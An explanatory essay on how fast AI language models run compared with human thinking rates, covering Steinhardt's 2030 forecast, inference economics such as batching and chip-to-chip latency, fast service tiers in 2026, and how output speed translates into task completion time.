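# Running AI models faster than humans think: what it does to task times and to the labour one organisation can deploy

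## What does it mean for a model to think faster than a person?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that reads and writes text. Unlike a person, a model has no natural pace. Its speed depends on the chips it runs on and how its operator has arranged them, and the operator can run many copies at the same time. Anyone forecasting how such models will affect research, computer security or employment therefore needs to know how capable they are, how much sooner a model would finish a piece of work than a person would, and how much work its owner could get out of it in a year.

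In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, imagined "GPT2030", a system with the abilities, computing resources and speed projected for large language models in 2030. Steinhardt's median forecast was that it would work five times as fast as a person thinks, and the middle half of the probability ran from half human speed to 20 times human speed. The operator could raise the median speed to 125 times human speed by accepting a fifth of the total output from the same chips. At that speed, mental work that takes a person a day would take minutes, provided that it suited the model's skills, which would be stronger than people's at some tasks and weaker at others.

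The figure of 5 rests more on judgement than on a trend line. In early April 2023 Lev McKinney timed two OpenAI models for the essay by having them count upwards from 1, and got about 370 words per minute from GPT-4 and 1,200 from GPT-3.5-turbo. Steinhardt compared these with a figure of 380 words per minute for human thought, which put GPT-4 about level with a person and GPT-3.5-turbo at about three times human speed. Bigger models tend to run slower, while better chips and software make them faster, and after more than ten hours with the data Steinhardt was still very uncertain which effect would be larger. Five times human speed was roughly the point where more speed would stop being of much practical use. The 125 is the same guess multiplied by 25, so it is just as uncertain, with a range of 12.5 to 500.

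### Tokens, copies and throughput

Models process text as tokens, short pieces that are each about three quarters of an English word on average. One run of the model, called a forward pass, ordinarily produces the next token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again. The model must generate a single stream of text serially, since it cannot compute the 500th token before it has the 499th.

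A copy is one stream of a model's work, and many copies can share the same chips. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces. Throughput is the total tokens per second that a set of chips produces across all the copies it runs.

As an invented example, suppose a set of chips runs ten copies of a model, each at 50 tokens per second. A 600-word memo is about 800 tokens, so one copy writes it in 800 forward passes, which take 16 seconds. Total throughput is 500 tokens per second, and the ten copies can finish ten memos in the same 16 seconds. If the operator rearranges the chips to run two copies, each at 100 tokens per second, one memo takes 8 seconds instead of 16. But throughput drops to 200 tokens per second, so ten memos take 40 seconds instead of 16.

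### Faster, more numerous or better

People use "AI will think faster" to mean at least three different things. One copy of a model may produce more tokens per second. The operator may run more copies, which completes more work per day but doesn't produce any single answer sooner unless the work can be split. Or the model may think better, so that it needs fewer steps to reach an answer or finds one that a weaker model could not have found at any speed.

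The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster.

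Steinhardt's sped-up model builds on Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which can do whatever a human can. But Steinhardt expected the model to fail at some tasks people find easy and master some they find hard, and preferred to call it a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human". A 125-fold speed-up doesn't help with a task the model gets wrong every time.

Speed can partly substitute for intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives the example of a robotic hand with a high-speed camera that plays rock-paper-scissors. The hand wins every round without any insight into its opponent, because the camera detects the human's fingers starting to move early enough for the hand to form the winning shape. Running more copies of a model can also improve quality, if ten of them attempt the same problem and a reliable method picks the best attempt.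 The essay's broader point is that the speed of human thought is not a natural limit, and that a machine no cleverer than a person could still be much faster. That seems right, but it leaves open how to measure "faster", and human thinking speed is awkward to measure.

### How fast does a person think?

Nobody can count the words in a thought directly, so Steinhardt compared several human rates. People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at about 300, and can follow recorded speech at two to three times the normal rate, or roughly 400. For thinking itself, Steinhardt found a rate of 380 words per minute for "elliptic" thought, the clipped fragments in which people talk to themselves, and about 4,200 if the fragments are expanded into complete sentences. Steinhardt settled on 380 because it is close to the rates for reading and listening.

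A human thinking rate of 380 words per minute is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second, at four tokens to every three words. A copy's token speed-up is its output speed divided by this rate. A model at 5 times human speed produces about 42 tokens per second, and one at 125 times produces about 1,042. If task time depended only on token speed, an eight-hour day of thinking would take 96 minutes at the lower speed and 3.8 minutes at the higher one.

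Both thinking rates come from one experiment, which Steinhardt cites as Korba (2016) but which dates from 1990. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, a survey of inner speech research, describes the procedure. Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads. For each problem, they reported the elliptical inner speech they had used, which gave an estimate of the number of words. They then expanded this into a full statement of how they had solved the problem, which gave the extended count, equivalent to more than 4,000 words per minute.

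Someone who solves a problem in six seconds would, at Steinhardt's two rates, report 38 words of fragments and then need 420 words to explain them. Nobody recites 420 words in six seconds, even silently. The figure of 4,200 words per minute measures how much explanation a few seconds of thought can require afterwards, and it depends on people's own reports of what went through their minds. Some of the explanation may well be tidying-up done after the problem was solved.

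People say whole sentences in their heads only slightly faster than they say them aloud. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) had 20 adults make up sentences both silently and aloud, and time themselves. The silent sentences were faster by a small but statistically significant margin. Self-timing is a crude method, as the paper acknowledges, but the timings would have to be off by an enormous factor to hide a rate of 4,200 words per minute.

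Research on inner speech suggests why the two counts can be so far apart. To speak, a person settles on a meaning, finds words and grammar for it, and plans the movements of the mouth. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) places inner speech on a scale by how far it gets through these steps. The scale runs from the most condensed kind, which stops at the meaning and has lost most of its sound and even its grammar, to the most expanded kind, which the person experiences as a voice in the head. So a person who thinks in fragments has skipped much of the work of putting thoughts into words.

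If we take 4,200 words per minute as the yardstick instead, the model's output of about 47,500 words per minute gives roughly an 11-fold difference rather than a 125-fold one.

| Human yardstick | Words per minute | Model at 1,900 words per minute | Model at 47,500 words per minute | Eight-hour day at 47,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 12 times | 297 times | 1.6 minutes |
| Reading | 300 | 6.3 times | 158 times | 3.0 minutes |
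| Condensed inner speech | 380 | 5 times | 125 times | 3.8 minutes |
| Rate implied in *AI 2027* | 600 | 3.2 times | 79 times | 6.1 minutes |
| Inner speech expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 0.45 times | 11 times | 42 minutes |

Dividing by 4,200 makes the model in Steinhardt's median forecast slower than a person, and its accelerated version 11 times faster. A working day's thinking would still fit into less than an hour, which is a big change but much less startling.

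A reasonable argument for the larger number, 4,200, is that language models mostly write in full sentences, even when reasoning towards an answer. If a model has to spell out in 420 words what a person grasps in 38, full text should be compared with full text. But the 4,200 figure comes from short puzzles, and over a working day people reread, hesitate and lose track. A model also doesn't have to write out every step that a participant would include when explaining a solution to an experimenter. The 380 figure is best treated as a convention. It is close to the other rates for taking in or handling language, and it makes forecasts comparable. Someone who wants a cautious estimate could reasonably divide the model's speed by a number several times larger.

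*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing-power supplement to the April 2025 AI scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that humans think faster than Steinhardt does. It equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which makes human thought 10 words per second, or the 600 per minute in the table. On Steinhardt's scale, that "50 times human speed" would be about 79 times. The supplement is not quite consistent, because it also describes 300,000 copies as running at around 20 times human speed and, in one of its own tables, at 230 tokens per second, which implies human thought of about 520 words per minute.

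### Ten bits per second

Another line of research looks only at what people do, rather than counting the words in their heads. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The estimate is based on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

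Typing is the simplest case. An expert types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The force of the keystrokes does not count, because it does not change the text.

Slow fingers seem to be at most part of the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any hand movement. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards at record speed comes to about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list higher estimates for reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and their highest figure is 50, for recognising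 objects.

Their conversion for typing gives a rough check on the two thinking rates. At five characters to a word and one bit to a character, 380 words per minute is about 32 bits per second, which is in the range for reading. At the same conversion, 4,200 words per minute is 350 bits per second, seven times the highest rate on the list. The first figure is probably too low because fragments are harder to predict than full sentences, and the second is too high because many words in a full explanation could be guessed from the fragments. Still, the check suggests that most of the extra words in the expanded count don't represent extra thought.

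However, the 10 bits per second figure cannot replace words per minute as a yardstick, because it measures behavioural output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, points out that the estimates all come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, which leaves room for a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. How large that stream might be is an open empirical question. If it is large, every speed-up in the table overstates how much faster the model thinks than a person.

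### What a count of words misses

Even with an agreed rate for human thought, the comparison is imperfect because a model's output is often finished writing, such as working code or an argument with references, which people produce far more slowly than they think. A model producing 47,500 words per minute is about 400 times as fast as an expert typist at 120, and the typist is only copying existing text. For work whose product is text, the ratio of 125 may therefore understate the model's lead.

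Much of human thinking is wordless. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* reports that psychologists who signalled people at random moments and then interviewed them closely found inner speech in about 26% of the samples on average. Some people reported none, and others reported it nearly all the time. The rest of the samples consisted of images, feelings, sensations and wordless thoughts. An engineer who pictures a part from different angles may be doing a good deal of work that a words-per-minute measure would miss.

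The number of tokens per word is also uncertain. Steinhardt used four tokens for every three words because OpenAI suggested that ratio, but suspected that three tokens for every two words, or even two tokens per word, would be more realistic. At two tokens per word, a person thinking at 380 words per minute processes 12.7 tokens per second, so a model producing 1,042 tokens per second is 82 times as fast instead of 125.

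Wordiness probably matters most. Steinhardt noted that a language model gets less done per word than a person does, and doubted that training could make models as terse as human thought, even if it removed much of the padding. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives a more hopeful view, and suggests cutting dead-end branches from a model's reasoning, phrasing the rest more tersely, and using larger vocabularies in which each token carries more information. If a model needs ten words for every one in a person's head, its 125-fold speed advantage falls to 12.5-fold, and the day's thinking takes 38 minutes.

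## How fast can models be run, and what does the speed cost?

In April 2023 GPT-4 produced 8.2 tokens per second (493 per minute) in McKinney's test, almost exactly the human thinking rate. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), a few customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second on a new service tier, Ultrafast. That is 90 times the human rate. OpenAI said Ultrafast was up to 14 times as fast as its Standard tier, so Standard ran at about 54 tokens per second, or 6.4 times the human rate.

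The default speed that Steinhardt forecast for 2030, 5 times human speed, therefore arrived about four years early, and Ultrafast is nearly three quarters of the way to the 125-fold version. But 750 is a vendor's best case, and OpenAI did not disclose how much throughput it gives up to reach it. Steinhardt also forecast this loss of throughput, which is much harder to check from outside than the speed.

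Speeds did not rise steadily in between. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay reported that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 slowed from about 3,000 tokens per minute soon after its release to about 1,200 later, or from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times. One plausible reason is that more customers were sharing the same chips.

### Fast tiers in late 2026

Ultrafast went from a limited preview to an ordinary product in about seven weeks. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, announced for the chipmaker Nvidia that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could generate tokens up to 8 times faster than on its Standard tier. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, every GPT-6 Astra customer can use this mode through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. An Ultrafast version of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later.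 IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its speed as up to 8 times that of Standard and its price as 6 times Standard's, or $60 per million output tokens. In OpenAI's own apps for coding and office work, only subscribers to certain plans can use it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists its price per million output tokens as $40 on the Standard tier, $20 for Batch jobs and $80 for Fast mode. Ultrafast, the fastest tier, costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 from March. It will then cost 12 times as much as Batch, the slowest tier.

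Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, has a Fast mode, but its launch coverage mentions no equivalent of Ultrafast. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. OpenAI offered the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, independently measured Fable 5.2's ordinary output speed at 103 tokens per second in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

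| Model and tier | Tokens per second | Times human thinking rate | Price relative to Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 6.4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to about 134 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | limited preview |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Standard | 103 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Fast | up to about 258 | 31 | 2 |

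The two Fast rows multiply a Standard speed by the vendor's advertised maximum gain, so customers will often get less. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode has no guaranteed speed. Vendors' comparisons with rivals also need care. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), written for Cerebras, whose chips powered the August preview, puts the service at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5. This compares the service's maximum speed with Fable 5's measured speed on an ordinary tier. The service's maximum of 750 tokens per second is about 3 times the advertised maximum of Fable 5.2's Fast mode.

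### Why a single copy wastes the chip

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while it runs. They are stored in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, and the chip has to fetch them again for every forward pass. Fetching them takes far longer than doing the arithmetic, and this difference largely determines what it costs to run a model faster.

*How fast can an LLM go?*, an engineer's article last revised in July 2026, calculates the speed of a model with 70 billion weights on two Nvidia H100 chips. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 69 gigabytes. The two chips together can read 6.7 terabytes per second, so a forward pass, which has to read every weight, takes at least 10.3 milliseconds. A single copy could therefore produce at most 97 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token is two operations per weight, which the chips could finish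 in about 0.035 milliseconds, so their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means running many copies in step. The chips fetch each weight once and use it to compute the next token for every copy in the batch. Each copy also adds some reading of its own, because the chips must fetch its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all the text it has handled so far. In the article's example this is about 250 megabytes per copy. With 64 copies a pass takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each copy slows by about a fifth, from about 96 tokens per second to 78, while total throughput rises about 50-fold, from 96 tokens per second to about 5,000.

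As the batch grows, each further loss of speed saves less money. At about 295 tokens per pass on these chips, arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights, and beyond that point a bigger batch only slows every copy down. These figures are ideal, and according to the article, real systems mostly reach between 20% and 50% of them. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost 2.6-fold. If fetching weights had been the only expense, six times as many requests would have cut the cost sixfold.

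Batching explains why slow service is cheap, but shrinking the batch does little to speed up each copy. In the example, going from 64 copies back to one would raise each copy's speed by less than a quarter and cut total throughput by 98%. For a copy to run much faster than 97 tokens per second, the operator has to spread each forward pass over more chips.

### Deriving the k² rule

A forward pass mostly consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a large grid of weights, a few hundred times in a row. Each multiplication depends on the result of the one before, but the work within each one is easy to split between chips. Four chips can each read a quarter of the weights and do a quarter of the arithmetic at the same time, then send each other their partial results and add them up.

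Steinhardt's rule describes how far an operator can take this. Suppose the grid is d by d and each chip holds an m-by-m tile of it, so the group needs (d/m)² chips. The group serves a batch of b copies. For each multiplication, a chip does arithmetic in proportion to m²b, reads m² weights from its memory, and exchanges inputs and outputs with other chips in proportion to mb. Now the operator divides both m and b by k.

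| | Before | Change | With k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per chip | m²b | divided by k³ | divided by 125 |
| Weights each chip reads | m² | divided by k² | divided by 25 |
| Numbers each chip exchanges | mb | divided by k² | divided by 25 |
| Chips in a group | (d/m)² | multiplied by k² | multiplied by 25 |
| Copies a group serves | b | divided by k | divided by 5 |

If the system was well balanced before the change, arithmetic, reading and exchanging all took about the same time. After the change, arithmetic takes 1/k³ as long, but the chips still have to wait for reading and exchanging, which take 1/k² as long. A forward pass is therefore k² times faster, but utilisation falls, with the arithmetic units busy only 1/k of the time.

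The number of copies follows from the last two rows. If each group has k² times as many chips, a fixed stock of chips forms 1/k² as many groups, and each group serves 1/k as many copies. The operator therefore runs 1/k³ as many copies, each k² times as fast, so total throughput falls by a factor of k.

With k = 5, an operator running 12,500 copies at 5 times human speed could instead run 100 copies at 125 times human speed. Total output would fall from about 520,000 tokens per second to 104,000, but the 25-fold speed-up would be well worth that loss to anyone who needs results quickly. Steinhardt expected the rule to hold for speed-ups of at least 100-fold. As an illustration, Steinhardt calculated that an operator could spread each large multiplication in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, over 576 chips in 72 machines. Perfect division would make the multiplication 72 times as fast as on one machine,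 but Steinhardt reduced the estimate to 30 times to allow for overheads.

### The delay between chips

The derivation counts how much data the chips exchange but ignores latency, the minimum time that even a very short message takes to arrive. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a research group's summary of its work on the subject, gives an example. One common method of adding up partial results across an eight-chip H100 server takes 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte. A model with 80 layers and four such exchanges per layer needs 320 of them for each token. Together they take 9.6 milliseconds, which limits a copy to about 104 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chips calculate.

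The full paper, by Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with a simple version that assumes a quicker method of exchange, at about one microsecond per hop between chips. In a group of N chips, each exchange involves roughly √N of them, and the message has to go around that set twice. If reading weights takes as long as the arithmetic or longer, the time per token is approximately

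layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + (time for one chip to read all the weights) ÷ N

The first part grows as the operator adds chips and the second part shrinks. At some group size the two trends cancel out, and any further chips make the model slower. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and two bytes per weight, one H100 would need about 42 milliseconds to read all the weights, if they fitted in its memory. The formula then gives these times:

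| Chips in the group | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | about 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 6.3 ms | about 160 |

Under Steinhardt's rule, speed rises in proportion to the number of chips in a group, so going from 8 chips to 26 should make the model more than 3 times as fast. Here the model gets only about 50% faster, and increasing the group to 104 chips removes nearly all of that gain.

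Erdil calculates the maximum speed of several models on H100s. Llama 3 8B could reach 966 tokens per second, or 116 times human speed, but larger models are much slower. GPT-3 could reach 148 tokens per second. If outside reports of GPT-4's design are right, it could reach 56 tokens per second with 173 chips per group, which is less than 7 times human speed. So under Erdil's simple model, OpenAI could not have run GPT-4 at 125 times human speed on H100s at any price.

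The two approaches give very different speeds for GPT-3. Eight of the older A100 chips can read its weights about 47 times per second, so a 30-fold gain would give about 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's maximum is roughly a tenth of that, on newer chips. Steinhardt knew that latency would eventually end the gains and left it out for simplicity, but for large models on this hardware it matters almost from the start.

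By the same formula, when the best group size is large, the minimum time per token grows with the number of layers to the power ⅔, multiplied by the number of weights to the power ⅓. Designers add layers roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights. As a rule of thumb, the time per token therefore grows with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Doubling memory bandwidth raises the speed by only about a quarter.

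Measured times per token grow roughly as the square root of model size. Google's PaLM models had best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the smallest by the square root gives about 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. McKinney's timings of small open models gave a similar exponent of 0.6, even though each ran on a single chip, with no communication between chips. The exact exponent therefore shouldn't be given too much weight, but bigger models clearly do run slower, and the slowdown is much less than proportional to their size.

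The formula applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. A single copy then reads far fewer weights per token than the model's total size suggests. This is one way models could keep growing without slowing down as much as the square root implies.

The simple version underestimates the cost of speed. It puts the cost per token at maximum speed at only about three times that of the cheapest possible service, which Erdil calls unrealistic because it assumes that the network can carry unlimited data. In the fuller model, operators who want speed have to shrink the batch to limit the data that chips exchange, and the cost per token can rise much further.

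### What a tenfold speed-up costs in practice

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark of how fast different combinations of chips and software can run a model. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives one example from the benchmark in which the output speed for each user rises about 10-fold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, or from 3 to 31 times human speed. Throughput per chip falls about 30-fold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Under the k² rule, a 10-fold speed-up needs a k of 3.2, so throughput should fall only about 3-fold.

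The difference is even larger when measured in copies. Dividing throughput by speed gives 236 copies per chip at the slow end and 0.8 at the fast end, a reduction of about 300-fold, compared with about 33-fold under the rule.

These throughput figures may include prompt tokens, which the model reads but does not write. Shan and colleagues define throughput as the tokens a system produces for all its users, which suggests output alone. But elsewhere they report 160 "total" tokens per second per chip for an eight-chip server that writes 340 tokens per second for a single user. Output alone would be 42.5 per chip, so the total seems to include prompt tokens. The prompts in that test were eight times as long as the answers.

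If the figures of 5,900 and 200 tokens per second also include prompts in that proportion, the output per chip would be a ninth as large, at about 660 and 22 tokens per second. Each chip would then run about 26 copies at the slow setting and 0.09 at the fast one, so each fast copy would need about a dozen chips. The 30-fold ratio is the same either way, because every request has the same mix of prompt and answer. But any estimate of labour based on these throughput figures is uncertain by a factor of nine.

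The benchmark is an imperfect test of Steinhardt's rule, because the rule describes an ideal arrangement over as many chips as it takes, while the benchmark covers only arrangements that existing software supports. Some of the 30-fold loss comes from overheads that better engineering can remove, and some from the fast end of the curve, where batches are so small that shrinking them further gains hardly any speed, as in the 70-billion-weight example above. But operators have to work with the software and chips they have. If the measured trade-off continued at the same rate, a 25-fold speed-up would reduce throughput about 100-fold, rather than the 5-fold Steinhardt expected. More likely, the conventional software in this test could not reach that speed.

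OpenAI's prices suggest a loss of throughput between these two estimates. OpenAI charges 6 times the Standard price for an Ultrafast mode that is up to 8 times as fast. For an 8-fold speed-up, the k² rule gives a 2.8-fold loss of throughput, and the SemiAnalysis trade-off gives about 20-fold. Prices are only a loose guide to costs, because they include a profit margin or a subsidy, and the temporary half-price offer on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI has some freedom in setting them. The Standard tier is also probably some way below maximum throughput already, so the step up to Ultrafast costs less than it would from the slowest setting. Still, if the loss were 20-fold, OpenAI would be selling Ultrafast at about a third of what it costs to provide. It would be surprising if OpenAI had planned that, so its engineers have probably done better than the benchmark.

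Long inputs make models harder to run quickly. The benchmark's prompts are 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long, but the median input is 140,000 tokens in the recordings of real coding agents that SemiAnalysis is turning into a new test. In the 70-billion-weight example, each token adds 164 kilobytes to the stored results, so a copy working on 140,000 tokens must read 23 gigabytes of its own stored results on every pass, a third as much as the weights. Copies working on different texts cannot share that reading, so batching them saves much less. Designers have responded by compressing the stored results, as in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The compression requires extra arithmetic, but Erdil's analysis treats it as a large saving in memory.

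### Ways round the limit

The cheapest way to get more speed is speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. It can do this because a model can process existing text in parallel, as it does when reading a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies its own token there. If it accepts three guesses, one pass produces four tokens with one reading of the weights and one round of exchanges between chips. The method needs more arithmetic, but in fast service the arithmetic units are otherwise partly idle. Epoch AI finds that speculative decoding can double the speed of large models at the same cost and with no loss of quality.

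Changing a model's design can also make it faster. Each layer usually carries out two main steps one after the other. Google's PaLM runs them in parallel, which can cut the exchanges between chips from four per layer to two. By Erdil's approximate formula for large models, halving the exchanges raises the maximum speed by about 60%.

Better software may offer the largest speed gain on existing chips. An ordinary system runs a forward pass as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each takes time to start up, finish and write its results to memory. These delays hardly matter with a large batch, but they take up most of the time with a batch of one. Shan and colleagues calculate that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could produce 3,047 tokens per second for one copy of GLM-5, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, if reading the weights were the only limit. The best conventional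 system in their tests with short prompts produced 256 tokens per second.

A system named TileRT replaces the thousands of small programs with a single one that stays on the chips as long as the model is generating text. Its compiler plans the whole forward pass in advance, so that one part of a chip can load weights while another calculates and a third sends results to other chips. On an eight-chip server, TileRT also assigns one chip to pick out which parts of the earlier text matter for the next token, while the other seven do the heavy calculation. Shan and colleagues measured 494 tokens per second on one such server, which is 59 times human speed and 1.9 times the best conventional result. With 8,000-token prompts, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second.

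TileRT used one byte per weight, against half a byte for the best conventional result, so it had to read twice as much data. At that precision the theoretical limit is about 1,500 tokens per second, and TileRT reaches a third of it. SemiAnalysis worked with TileRT's developers on these tests, but ran them on its own open benchmark. TileRT's drawbacks are that each server handles only one request at a time and that the developers have to prepare the program separately for every model design. In August 2026 the publicly available version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai were already using TileRT for commercial fast tiers.

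Models have begun to do some of this engineering themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten heavily used chip programs and had designed and run hundreds of experiments on faster generation, under human direction. OpenAI says that the rewritten programs helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that the experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. These gains are modest compared with TileRT's, but skilled engineers had already worked on the system for years.

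Other companies change the chip. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory stacked beside the processor. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights on the wafer, next to the circuits that use them. According to Shan and colleagues, one of its CS-3 systems can read 21 petabytes per second, about 330 times as much as the eight-chip B200 server. Groq, whose technology Nvidia now sells, also relies on memory inside the chip, and its compiler schedules every operation in advance.

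On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip has little of it. A CS-3 holds 44 gigabytes. At one byte each, GLM-5's 744 billion weights alone would fill 17 such systems. An operator buying this hardware pays for a lot of silicon per copy of the model, but gets speeds that are hard to match with GPUs, the more general chips that Nvidia and AMD make. GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second came from Cerebras systems.

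An operator can get more output from such expensive hardware by moving prompt reading to other chips. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it has to write its answer token by token, which mostly keeps the memory busy, so it makes sense to use different chips for the two jobs. In the 70-billion-weight example, reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 37 milliseconds and writing an answer of the same length takes 13 seconds. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that Cerebras moved prompt reading to AMD's GPUs and got 5 times the throughput per megawatt from the combined system, with no loss of output speed. This is a vendor's measurement from one afternoon, on a fairly small open model with 120 billion weights. The gain must also depend on prompt length, since a service with short prompts and long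 answers has little prompt reading to move.

Most fast service may not need special chips. OpenAI's August preview needed Cerebras hardware, but by October, as Harris reports, GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode was running on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200. Its advertised speedup was 8-fold, compared with 14-fold for the preview. Shan and colleagues argue that GPUs have an advantage that raw speed figures don't show, which is that a company can quickly change how much of its capacity is fast. With a large stock of GPUs, it can run thousands of slow copies in the morning, switch some of the chips to running a few very fast copies when something urgent comes up, and switch them back an hour later. A company that buys special chips sets its fast capacity at the time of purchase and needs months to change it.

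## How much sooner does a faster model finish a task?

An Ultrafast copy of GPT-5.6 Sol produces text up to 90 times as fast as a person thinks, but it doesn't finish a task 90 times as soon. The model may need far more tokens than a person would think through in doing the same task, and part of its time goes on things other than producing tokens. One formula covers both effects:

task time = (tokens generated in sequence ÷ output speed) + time spent on everything else

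Everything else includes reading inputs, running code, searching the web and waiting for other computers to respond. Tokens count only if the model has to generate them one after another. The task speed-up is the time a person needs for the task divided by the model's task time.

### Tokens per task

In an essay on how many "digital workers" AI companies could run, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The tasks came from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. At the human thinking rate, an hour is 30,000 tokens, so GPT-5 needed 3.3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person. Its speed advantage on the task shrinks by the same factor. At 750 tokens per second, it would produce tokens 90 times as fast as a person but finish the task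 2.7 to 27 times as fast.

| Output speed (tokens per second) | Tokens needed | Generation time | Task speed-up | Task speed-up with five minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (Standard) | 100,000 | 31 minutes | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 54 (Standard) | 1 million | 5.1 hours | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 750 (Ultrafast) | 100,000 | 2.2 minutes | 27 | 8.3 |
| 750 (Ultrafast) | 1 million | 22 minutes | 2.7 | 2.2 |
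| 1,042 (125 times human speed) | 100,000 | 1.6 minutes | 38 | 9.1 |
| 1,042 (125 times human speed) | 1 million | 16 minutes | 3.8 | 2.9 |

At Standard speed, a model that needs a million tokens takes five times as long as the person. Five minutes of waiting, which one slow program test could easily take, cuts the best Ultrafast speedup from 27-fold to about 8-fold. With the same wait, raising the speed to Steinhardt's 125 times human speed increases the speedup only to 9-fold.

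The example combines GPT-5's token counts with the speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that may need more or fewer tokens. It also treats every token as output, as Epoch AI did when it estimated the cost. If the counts include text that the model only reread, the generation times are too long, perhaps by a lot. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two AI coding tools and found that the models processed nearly 300 input tokens for every output token.

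The number of tokens a task needs also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the task speed-up for translation could exceed the token speed-up.

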